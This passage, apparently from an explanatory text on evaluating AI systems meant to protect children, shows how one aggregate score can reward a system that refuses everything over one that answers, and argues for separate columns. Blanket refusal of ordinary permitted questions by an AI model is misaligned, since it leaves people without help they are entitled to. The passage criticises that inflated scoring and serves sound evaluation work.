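The last two systems are both 80% accurate when they answer questions about children, and differ only in when they refuse. The system that refuses everything has shown no ability, yet its overall score is higher than that of the system that answers everything. If the test had 150 questions about children and 50 about intelligence, the system that refuses everything would score 25% and the one that answers everything would score 60%. A single score therefore depends on how many questions the tester wanted systems to refuse, so a developer choosing a system to protect children needs the separate columns.
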